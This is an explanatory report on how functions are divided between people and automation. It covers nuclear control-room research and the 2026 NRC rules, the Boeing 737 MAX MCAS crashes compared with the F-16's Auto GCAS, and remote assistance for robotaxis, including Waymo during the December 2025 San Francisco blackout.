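A simulator can only test failures that somebody has thought of. The TMI-2 operators had also trained on a simulator, but nobody had programmed it to reproduce the conditions they met on the morning of the accident.

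Under the guidance, designers at the fourth step should consider performance demands, human and machine limitations, existing practice, operating experience, regulations, technical feasibility and cost. The guidance has no formula for weighing these factors, so two competent teams could document good reasons for different allocations.

### How much to automate

Price, the lead author of a 1982 review of allocation methods for the NRC, doubted that designers would ever have the data that might settle such choices. The methods assumed that designers had many measurements of human performance and could adjust them to the conditions of a new plant. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," Price wrote in 1985. Jamieson and Skraaning quoted this more than thirty years later in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and thought it still held.

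A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues is the most ambitious attempt to draw a general rule from existing experiments. It covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it automated a later stage of the work, or the same stage at a higher level, or both. The experiments used very different measures, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if scores rise with every step up in automation and −1 if they fall with every step.

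The results fit what the researchers called the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation was associated with better routine work, but with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over. It was also associated with poorer situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system is doing and is about to do. The table compares the researchers' averages with what Jamieson and Skraaning found with licensed nuclear operators.

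| Outcome as automation increases | Average correlation in the meta-analysis | Licensed operators in a full simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 (16 experiments) | No effect found |
| Performance after a failure | −0.34 (9 experiments) | No effect found |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 (12 experiments) | No effect found |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 (11 experiments) | Improved |

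Onnasch and colleagues thought the sharpest change came when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In six experiments that covered this change, automation correlated +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. They advised designers who are seriously worried about failures to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak support for such a specific rule.

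Another weakness is that the participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four separately and found no consistent pattern. Airline pilots in a realistic simulator did better with more automation. Military personnel controlling unmanned aircraft did worse in one experiment and showed no difference in another. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. Of the four, only the experiment with the controllers tested what happened after a failure.

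For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning had licensed operators work in a simulator of a whole nuclear control room, with four levels of automation for the plant's procedures. More automation made no measurable difference to routine performance or workload, but situation awareness rose greatly. They did not find the expected harm to performance after failures.

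The rise in situation awareness is the more informative result because it contradicts the prediction. Finding no effect on performance after failures is harder to interpret, since an experiment can miss a real effect, particularly when its participants are licensed crews, who are hard to recruit in large numbers. However, in *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues tested experts at three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings. The trade-off seems likely to be real for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but it is still unclear whether it holds for trained crews who can rely on procedures and colleagues.

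The researchers also disagree about whether levels of automation are worth keeping as a design tool. David Kaber, who had run several of the experiments in the meta-analysis, accepted that the results conflicted and that the models were poor at predicting behaviour in real workplaces. He wanted more finely graded models, and argued against discarding the existing ones before something better existed. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that after 65 years the fault probably lay in the concept, and that a lack of alternatives was no reason to trust poor predictions. They pointed out that several airlines had tried rigid levels of automation and given them up, because pilots switch features on and off in combinations that don't fit an ordered scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Wickens (2017), in *Automation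 Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model and argued that simplifying some parts and elaborating others would answer some of Kaber's concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning had also encountered design questions that choosing a level of automation does not resolve. In a highly automated plant, should operators deal with many separate automatic systems or with a single one that represents them all? Should one crew member communicate with the automation, or should the whole crew hear the exchange? A team designing a control room has to settle these questions by testing the options with operators. The simulator tests in NUREG-0711 therefore matter more than the choice among five levels, because they produce data on the actual design where general data are missing.

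### Smaller crews and the 2026 rules

In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, more than a year before the legal deadline, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The regulation itself now requires function allocation. Under *Design requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, applicants must show how they assign safety functions to human action, automation, active safety features such as emergency pumps, passive safety features such as water that flows downhill into the reactor, or inherent characteristics of the plant. This adds a third option to the old comparison between people and machines, because a function that gravity performs needs neither an operator nor a computer.

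The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* also reflects the lesson of the TMI-2 light by requiring a direct indication of whether relief valves that matter to safety are open or closed.

The larger change is in staffing. The older rules set a minimum number of licensed operators per shift. Part 53 lets each applicant propose the number, positions and qualifications of its operators. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) said that this would match the crew to the design and the workload. Where safety depends on operators' actions, the applicant has to support its proposal with human-factors analyses and the NRC has to approve it. Every applicant must also explain how the shift can reach someone with engineering expertise who knows the plant if something happens that the procedures and training don't cover.

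The rules relax operator licensing most for self-reliant-mitigation facilities. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, these are plants whose designers can show that they meet the safety criteria without relying on anyone to act in an accident. Such plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of ones the NRC licenses individually. A plant must have enough of them to monitor the fuelled reactors continually and to ensure that somebody is always responsible. The operators must be able to receive plant data, send out maintenance staff, carry out the emergency plan and shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working.

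A trade group also asked the NRC to allow for running several remote plants from one control centre, and to license operators for a specific reactor design as well as for a location. The NRC agreed only in part, saying that an operator could hold a licence for more than one facility if they worked for the company licensed to run them. It noted that some operators at sites with several reactors already do. It also refused to drop the word "promptly" from a rule on correcting simulator errors, because operators who have practised on a faulty simulator may respond wrongly when the real plant behaves differently.

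NUREG-0711's approach is under revision, and *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) is part of that work. *Function Allocation* (2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, starts with two questions: whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either is no, people need a share of the work. The designer of a self-reliant plant in effect answers yes to both for accident response. The operator then has an almost purely monitoring role, with the authority to shut down the reactor and responsibility for the plant.

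Bainbridge's objections to that role are weaker if safety doesn't depend on it, since an inattentive operator could then do less harm. But the case for such a plant depends on its designers having considered the right accidents. The leak through TMI-2's stuck relief valve was a small one. When the NRC licensed the plant, it concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system, although a major federal study had found that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as damaging.

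## Two automatic flight controls: the Boeing 737 MAX and the F-16

At Three Mile Island, operators overrode an automatic system that had responded correctly. In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, the automation was wrong and the crews could not override it for long enough. The software that contributed to these crashes, which killed 346 people, was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' approval. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also acts without the pilot's approval. It takes control for a few seconds, and the US Air Force credits it with saving 12 pilots. Both systems are near the top of the ten-level scale for carrying out actions, so the level of automation cannot explain why their outcomes differed.

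### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX is a new version of an older airliner, with larger engines in redesigned housings. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, if the angle between it and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, grows too large. Boeing found in tests that the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up further when this angle was already high. Certification rules did not allow the control column to become easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, gives both as reasons for the MAX's automatic flight control.

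MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose angle determines whether the nose tends to rise or fall. Pilots adjust the same surface with switches on the control wheel, which they call trimming. As Boeing first delivered it, the software followed these steps:

1. It checked that the autopilot was off and that the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were fully in.
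2. It read the angle of attack from one sensor. The aircraft had two, one on each side, but only one of its two flight control computers ran MCAS on any flight, and that computer used only the sensor on its own side.
3. If the angle was above a threshold that varied with speed, it moved the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, at about 0.27 degrees per second.
4. When the angle fell again, it moved the stabilizer back.
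5. If a pilot used the trim switches, it stopped. Five seconds after the pilot let go, it started again if the sensor still gave a high angle.

The last step assumed that pilots would always trim the aircraft fully back to neutral. With a sensor stuck at a high reading, this step also created a loop in which each round could add another 2.5 degrees, so the limit on a single movement did not cap the total.

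Boeing had to disable a safeguard to make MCAS work. On a 737, pulling the control column back normally cuts off any nose-down trim, so a pilot who instinctively pulls back against faulty nose-down trim also stops it. MCAS had to trim nose-down while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing suspended the cut-off whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could still trim against MCAS, or turn off all electric trim with a pair of cutout switches beside the thrust levers and then trim by turning a wheel by hand.

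### What the pilots were not told

The flight manuals and training for the 737 MAX did not mention MCAS. Boeing had also intended every 737 MAX to display an AOA DISAGREE alert when the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but the software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20 per cent of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. After the first crash, a Boeing review board also concluded that the mistake did not affect safety, though the company brought the correction forward.

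Boeing argued that the alert did not require the pilots to do anything. KNKT gave it more weight, partly because it would have helped maintenance engineers. An engineer who reads AOA DISAGREE in a pilot's report follows a procedure that compares the sensors' values. The procedures for the alerts that did appear include no such check. Boeing had considered the alert's value during a flight, but the alert was also a signifier for the people who repaired the aircraft between flights.

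On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX after repeated faults in the captain's instruments. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. A test after installation should have revealed this, but the engineer did not record the values, and the photographs later offered as proof of the test showed a different aircraft.

On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from take-off to landing. The captain gave the controls to the first officer, compared the instruments and worked out that his own were wrong. After the flaps were retracted, the nose kept dropping, and the first officer found the column too heavy to hold. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain then turned off the trim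 with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again for the rest of the flight.

He wrote in the aircraft's log that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a light for the column's artificial feel had come on. He did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway trim or the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. KNKT attributed the omissions to his incomplete understanding of how these effects were connected. The engineer in Jakarta addressed the symptoms in the log, the tests passed, and the aircraft went back into service. The next crew had no record of the remedy that three pilots had seen work.

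### Lion Air flight 610

The aircraft left Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The captain flew, while the first officer handled the radio and the checklists. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. Within 40 seconds of takeoff, the crew also saw messages that the airspeeds and altitudes on their two displays disagreed. The first officer asked the air traffic controller what altitude the radar showed. The answer could not settle which display was right, because the radar shows the altitude that the aircraft transmits.

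Just under two minutes after take-off, the flaps finished retracting, which allowed MCAS to run. In ten seconds it moved the trim from 6.1 units to 3.8, on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down. The captain asked for the flaps again and trimmed the nose back up. After one more long nose-down movement, the flaps stayed out for almost two minutes. This kept MCAS from running, though the crew did not know the system existed. The crew then retracted the flaps. The cockpit recorder captured no discussion of this, and the manuals gave the crew no reason to connect the flaps with the trim.

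From 6:25 MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain trimmed against it each time, and he could hold his altitude as long as he kept the trim above 5 units. Meanwhile, the first officer was busy with the checklist for unreliable airspeed. About a minute after take-off, the captain had asked for its opening steps, which pilots must know by heart, but the first officer did not perform them and did not find the page until 6:25. The checklist was also poorly suited to the fault. Pilots using it are supposed to compare the airspeeds once the aircraft is trimmed and steady, a condition MCAS prevented. They are also supposed to distrust a reading that is more than 20 knots out, but the two displays differed by about 15. The controller knew of a "flight control problem" but had not heard the crew declare an emergency, and gave them eight changes of heading.

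At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. He did not explain that he had been trimming after every push, and Lion Air's procedures did not require him to. MCAS then ran for eight seconds and moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4. The first officer responded with short bursts of trim, mostly one or two seconds long, and pulled harder on the column, eventually with 103 pounds of force. The trim fell to 0.3 units. The recording ends one minute after he said "I have control".

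The first officer's training records noted difficulty with handling the aircraft and with finding the right checklist, so his limited skill was part of the problem. But the captain also handed over control without passing on what he had learned in the previous five minutes. KNKT could not determine why. The captain may not have realised how much he was trimming, or may have thought that any pilot would do the same.

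### Three seconds to respond

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It rated this hazard "major", below the two most severe grades, "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Only those two grades required formal analyses tracing how individual failures lead to an accident, so Boeing did not carry them out. KNKT thought one of these analyses could have exposed the dependence on a single sensor.

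The grade depended on what Boeing expected of pilots. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, Boeing assumed that a crew would respond within three seconds to any change in the flight. It expected the pilots to pull back, trim away the extra force at once, and use the cutout switches if the trim kept running. In three seconds MCAS moves the stabilizer by about 0.8 degrees, which a pilot can manage.

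On flight 610 the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds. He did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been running for about ten seconds, and on the second activation he took eight seconds. KNKT pointed out that he was reacting to the increasing force on the column, not to MCAS. The three-second assumption covers noticing that something is wrong, but the safety case also depended on the crew diagnosing the problem, which this crew never did.

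Boeing tested its expectations in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It tested a movement of 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, but not the 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command after Boeing extended it to low speeds. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the flight crew to trim out each one.

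The simulator tests also left out the false angle-of-attack reading that triggered MCAS, an omission the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concentrated on in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). A false reading also sets off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude messages. Boeing's test pilots therefore experienced a stabilizer that moved by itself in an otherwise normal cockpit, while the Lion Air pilots experienced it amid several warnings that pointed to other problems, with other checklists. Research that the NTSB reviewed indicates that competing alerts narrow people's attention and delay their responses. The NTSB saw a similar pattern in the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, where a string of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed probes.

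The NTSB compared the two accident flights with a Lion Air flight that landed safely the evening before the Lion Air crash. The pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and on none did they respond as Boeing had assumed. Since this includes the crew who landed safely, it is hard to defend the assumption by treating the pilots who died as exceptions. The board asked the FAA to make manufacturers test such assumptions with all the alerts a fault would produce, to develop better methods for testing them, and to require cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. The NTSB stated in a press release that it did not analyse the pilots' own actions.

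### The second crash and the redesign

Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false angle of attack reading and told pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The flight recorder indicates that the crew used the cutout switches after MCAS pushed the nose down a second time. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back hard to stay level. About half a minute before the impact, the electric trim was working again, and the pilots made two very brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later the automatic trim pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

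A written instruction was therefore not enough, even when a crew carried out its main step, because the order of the steps and the few seconds available left too little margin for error. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, and the FAA cleared a redesigned version in November 2020.

Boeing changed how the sensors feed MCAS, as Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, reported, and the redesign went further than that:

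- MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree.
- It acts once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, instead of repeating.
- It cannot move the stabilizer so far that a pilot pulling on the column is unable to counter it.
- The AOA DISAGREE message works on every aircraft.
- Pilots learn about MCAS and practise the relevant failures in a simulator.

The first three changes reduce the software's authority. The last two give people the information that Boeing's original assessment had taken for granted.

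### How Auto GCAS decides when to act

Auto GCAS has more authority than MCAS had, since it can roll an F-16 upright and pull it into a climb at five times the force of gravity. It exists to prevent crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of which way is up or passed out in a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

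Earlier equipment only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* why this did not work well. Warning systems gave many false alarms, so pilots learned to distrust them. A pilot might also misread a real warning or make the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot could not respond at all.

The newer system gets its position from GPS and compares the ground around and ahead of the aircraft with a stored digital map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. It keeps predicting the aircraft's path. When that path touches the outline of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, according to Air Force Reserve Command. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

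The harder problem was timing. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a cautious system would constantly interfere with their work. The designers ranked their aims in this order:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid a collision.

Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and they would lose its protection if frequent interruptions led them to do so. The ranking also means accepting some crashes, and the designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds that had happened before.

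To find out what counted as an interruption, test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. This gave the designers two points in time before an impact. After the first, pilots no longer regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance. At the second, the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues call the interval between them the nuisance budget:

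- nuisance budget = time to impact when a recovery stops being a nuisance − time to impact when a recovery is barely still possible

Auto GCAS has to start its recovery within that interval. The hardest recovery depends on the aircraft's capabilities, but the pilots' sense of timing was the same for all aircraft, and a single equation could approximate it.

Earlier systems had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide at high speed. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, described a case in which a student pilot lost control at about 17,000 feet and Auto GCAS began to recover the aircraft at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. A vertical dive at that speed would cover that height in about eight seconds.

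Two arrow-shaped marks called chevrons warn the pilot of a coming recovery. They appear on the head-up display, the transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, and move towards each other as the danger grows, meeting just before the system acts. The pilot does not have to do anything but can override the recovery, Defence Blog reported.

### The record of Auto GCAS

Before the Air Force put the system into service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Installation on F-16s began in September 2014. Within months, the system saved its first pilot by pulling the aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before it would have hit the ground, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

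The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest official count, crediting the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's earlier count, after a save in July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades to the F-16 system but reports no additional saves.

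The count of saves cannot confirm the 98 per cent figure, because it comes without an official list of crashes that the system failed to prevent. Some deaths mentioned in accounts of Auto GCAS happened in aircraft that did not have it, such as those of a test pilot, Major Aaron George, and the photographer flying with him in 2001. A few of the saved pilots might have pulled up in time without the system, although this is unlikely for any who were unconscious. Even so, a dozen saves are strong evidence that the system works, because each is based on a recorded recovery close to the ground.

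### Why pilots trusted it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California for 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots cared most that the system did not interrupt them without cause. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, the chevrons, and the way it pulled up, which matched their own training.

Test pilots see far more of how a system works than ordinary pilots do, and this group came from the community that had helped to develop the system. Niedober, Masequesmay and colleagues (2014), in another case study of the programme, attributed part of its success to close agreement between its engineers and test pilots. There is less evidence from squadron pilots, but it supports the same conclusion. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots and found that those who considered the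 system useful were much more likely to rely on it.

Pilots can trust Auto GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who believed it would always save them might fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool. The chevrons could make this worse, because they show pilots how much closer to the ground they can go. The 98 per cent estimate assumes that pilots fly as they did before the system, so it would be too high if they began to take more risks.

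### The two systems compared

| | MCAS as first delivered | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | One angle-of-attack sensor, with no comparison against the other | GPS position and predicted path, compared with a digital terrain map |
| Timing | As soon as the measured angle passed a threshold | Near the last moment at which a recovery can succeed, after a pilot would normally have acted |
| Limits on authority | 2.5 degrees per activation, but repeated for as long as the reading stayed high | A single type of recovery, after which the pilot has control again |
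| Visibility | No display of its own; pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column grow heavy | Chevrons that close before it acts |
| Override | Trim switches, which stopped it for five seconds, or cutout switches; pulling back did not stop it | Pilot override during a recovery, and an on/off option |
| Training | None, and no mention in the manuals | Demonstrations for test pilots and briefings for squadrons; the manoeuvre matches pilots' own training |

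The contrast is partly due to the systems' different purposes. MCAS was supposed to make the aircraft feel right to a pilot who was flying normally, so Boeing had a reason to keep it unobtrusive. Auto GCAS handles an emergency in which the pilot may be unconscious. False activations also have different consequences, since Auto GCAS makes the aircraft climb when the pilot does not want it to, whereas MCAS pushes an airliner's nose towards the ground, as it did shortly after take-off in both accidents.

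The rows do not matter equally. If MCAS had compared the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, differences of 21 and 59 degrees would have kept it from acting on either accident flight, whatever the pilots knew. The 737 MAX is therefore limited evidence that process matters more than capability, because the machine itself had a serious flaw. The evidence for process comes from the flight to Jakarta on the evening before the first crash, when a different crew landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault. They had spoken to the engineer about the replaced sensor, the captain had checked the instruments early on, and a third pilot was free to watch what the aircraft was doing. One successful flight cannot show which of these made the difference.

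### Authority without responsibility

Lion Air's training manual gave the captain both authority and responsibility for the safety of the flight. In practice, the captain remained responsible but had lost part of that authority to MCAS, which could move the stabilizer against the pilot's wishes and do so again after the pilot had corrected it.

A mismatch of this kind creates work, because a pilot who is responsible for something that software controls has to keep checking that the software is doing it properly. Johnson's study for NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, used such mismatches as one of eight measures for judging an allocation. The study simulated an airliner's descent and approach under four divisions of work, from highly automated to mostly manual, and marked every function for which the automation had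 the authority and the pilot the responsibility. It then counted the monitoring that these mismatches caused separately from the pilot's other monitoring.

The 737 MAX crews had to do this kind of monitoring without knowing it. Boeing's safety assessment relied on them to detect a false MCAS activation, counter it and shut off the trim, which in effect assigned them a function. A correct allocation requires, among other things, that whoever receives a function can perform it, and pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not monitor it. Afterwards, blame could easily fall on them because they were nearest to the failure.

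Auto GCAS also has authority that the pilot cannot supervise closely, since a recovery starts too late for anyone to check it first. The mismatch is smaller because it lasts only a few seconds and safety does not depend on the pilot catching the system's errors, which the designers and testers checked for in advance. The pilot mainly decides whether to leave the system on, and can do so before the flight, with time to think and some knowledge of how the system behaves.

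## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for advice

Auto GCAS takes over for a few seconds and does not rely on the pilot to check it. Companies testing self-driving cars at first relied instead on a safety driver, who sat at the wheel for hours, watching the software drive and ready to take over. Uber initially had two people in each test car but later cut the crew to one. Some months after that change, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, and also blamed Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency.

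This is the monitoring role that Fitts and Bainbridge had warned about. It is also expensive, since a taxi company that pays somebody to sit in every car saves no labour. Companies that run robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody at the wheel, therefore have the software drive and contact a person elsewhere when it is unsure. The software, rather than the person, now has to detect that it needs help. It also has to ask a question that someone far away can answer, and do something sensible while it waits.

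### How a Waymo car gets advice

Remote assistance is the industry's term for having a person elsewhere give a driverless vehicle information or advice without steering it. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) likened the staff who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers. A dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, whereas a Waymo agent deals with a car only when the car's software sends a request.

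According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software sends a request for advice when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone. The request goes to an available agent who is certified for that type of task. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean, and others involve finding a way around an obstacle.

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives around it. Most exchanges are questions and answers. For example, a car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones may ask which lane they close. The agent can mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. On one blocked, narrow street, an agent guided a car into a private driveway,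 which the software normally avoids, to let a truck through.

The software makes the final decision. It can reject or delay a suggestion, as one car did when a cyclist was about to enter the proposed path. It keeps making its own decisions while the agent is looking, and Waymo says the software usually resolves the question before an answer arrives. An answer takes a few seconds on average, and very little of that is transmission time. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

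Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, too few to watch them all. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

### What the other companies allow

The seven companies divide the work in different ways, according to their letters.

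| Company | What remote staff do | Whether they can drive the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, indicate lanes, propose paths | No, though a tool that edges a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph exists and has only been through training use |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path, with a view of what the car intends to do | No |
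| Motional | Approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another | No |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | No |

Waymo's cars ask remote staff questions, whereas Motional's car stops, describes the situation and sends a plan, so the remote agent knows what the car will do if they approve it. But people may approve such plans without much scrutiny, as they do with the approval prompts of AI coding agents. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022. They now account for about 6 per cent, because the software has become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. The remote agents are left with whatever the software still cannot do, which is how Bainbridge described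 the operator's job in 1983.

Two of the letters deal with what happens when nobody is free to answer. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of robotaxis available if necessary. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if a request gets no answer, for example by pulling off the freeway.

No company told Markey how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives, because the software resolves most of them itself. But without that number, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether 70 agents are enough on a day when unusually many vehicles ask for help.

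### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but it sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that the car should proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

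The arrangement worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that confirmation requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m. and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops. Ordinary traffic jams caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

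*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters had to move another at the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city acknowledged that its records could not cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

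Waymo had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution when it had few cars. In a small fleet, an unnecessary check takes one agent a few seconds. The check had also worked during smaller outages, so the company had little reason to revisit it. On a normal day, a shared pool of agents can absorb the requests because they are mostly unrelated. But in a large blackout the pool loses that advantage, because hundreds of cars need the same confirmation at the same time.

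The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures, since Waymo has not published the real ones. Suppose that 600 cars share 20 free agents, and that each answer takes half a minute. The agents can then give 40 answers a minute. If the cars ask for more than that, a queue forms, and it grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 40 requests a minute. From then on:

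- waiting time = cars ÷ answers per minute − driving time between requests − answering time

| Situation | Driving time between a car's requests | Agents | Wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 30 minutes | 20 | Almost none |
| Blackout | 4 minutes | 20 | 10.5 minutes |
| Blackout with twice the staff | 4 minutes | 40 | 3 minutes |
| Blackout, with cars asking a fifth as often | 20 minutes | 20 | Almost none |

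In the second row, dividing 600 cars by 40 answers a minute gives a full cycle of 15 minutes per car. Subtracting 4 minutes of driving and half a minute of answering leaves 10.5 minutes of waiting. At any moment, about 420 of the 600 cars would be in the queue, which would build up in about a quarter of an hour. Doubling the staff still leaves a three-minute wait, which counts as a stoppage under California's definition. Having the cars ask less often removes the queue without adding staff.

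The cars' behaviour while waiting was a separate design choice. Waymo describes its agents as advisers, but its filing to the commission says that cars unsure about a dark signal wait until an agent deals with the request. For that decision, the agent's answer worked as permission, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote that a vehicle that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than Waymo claims. He also speculated that poor sorting of requests could make delays worse than the shortage of agents alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who dealt with them in the wrong order might free none of them.

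Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context so they need fewer confirmations. This follows the last row of the table and is probably a better remedy than hiring. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said it had also created a triage system for operational problems. Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

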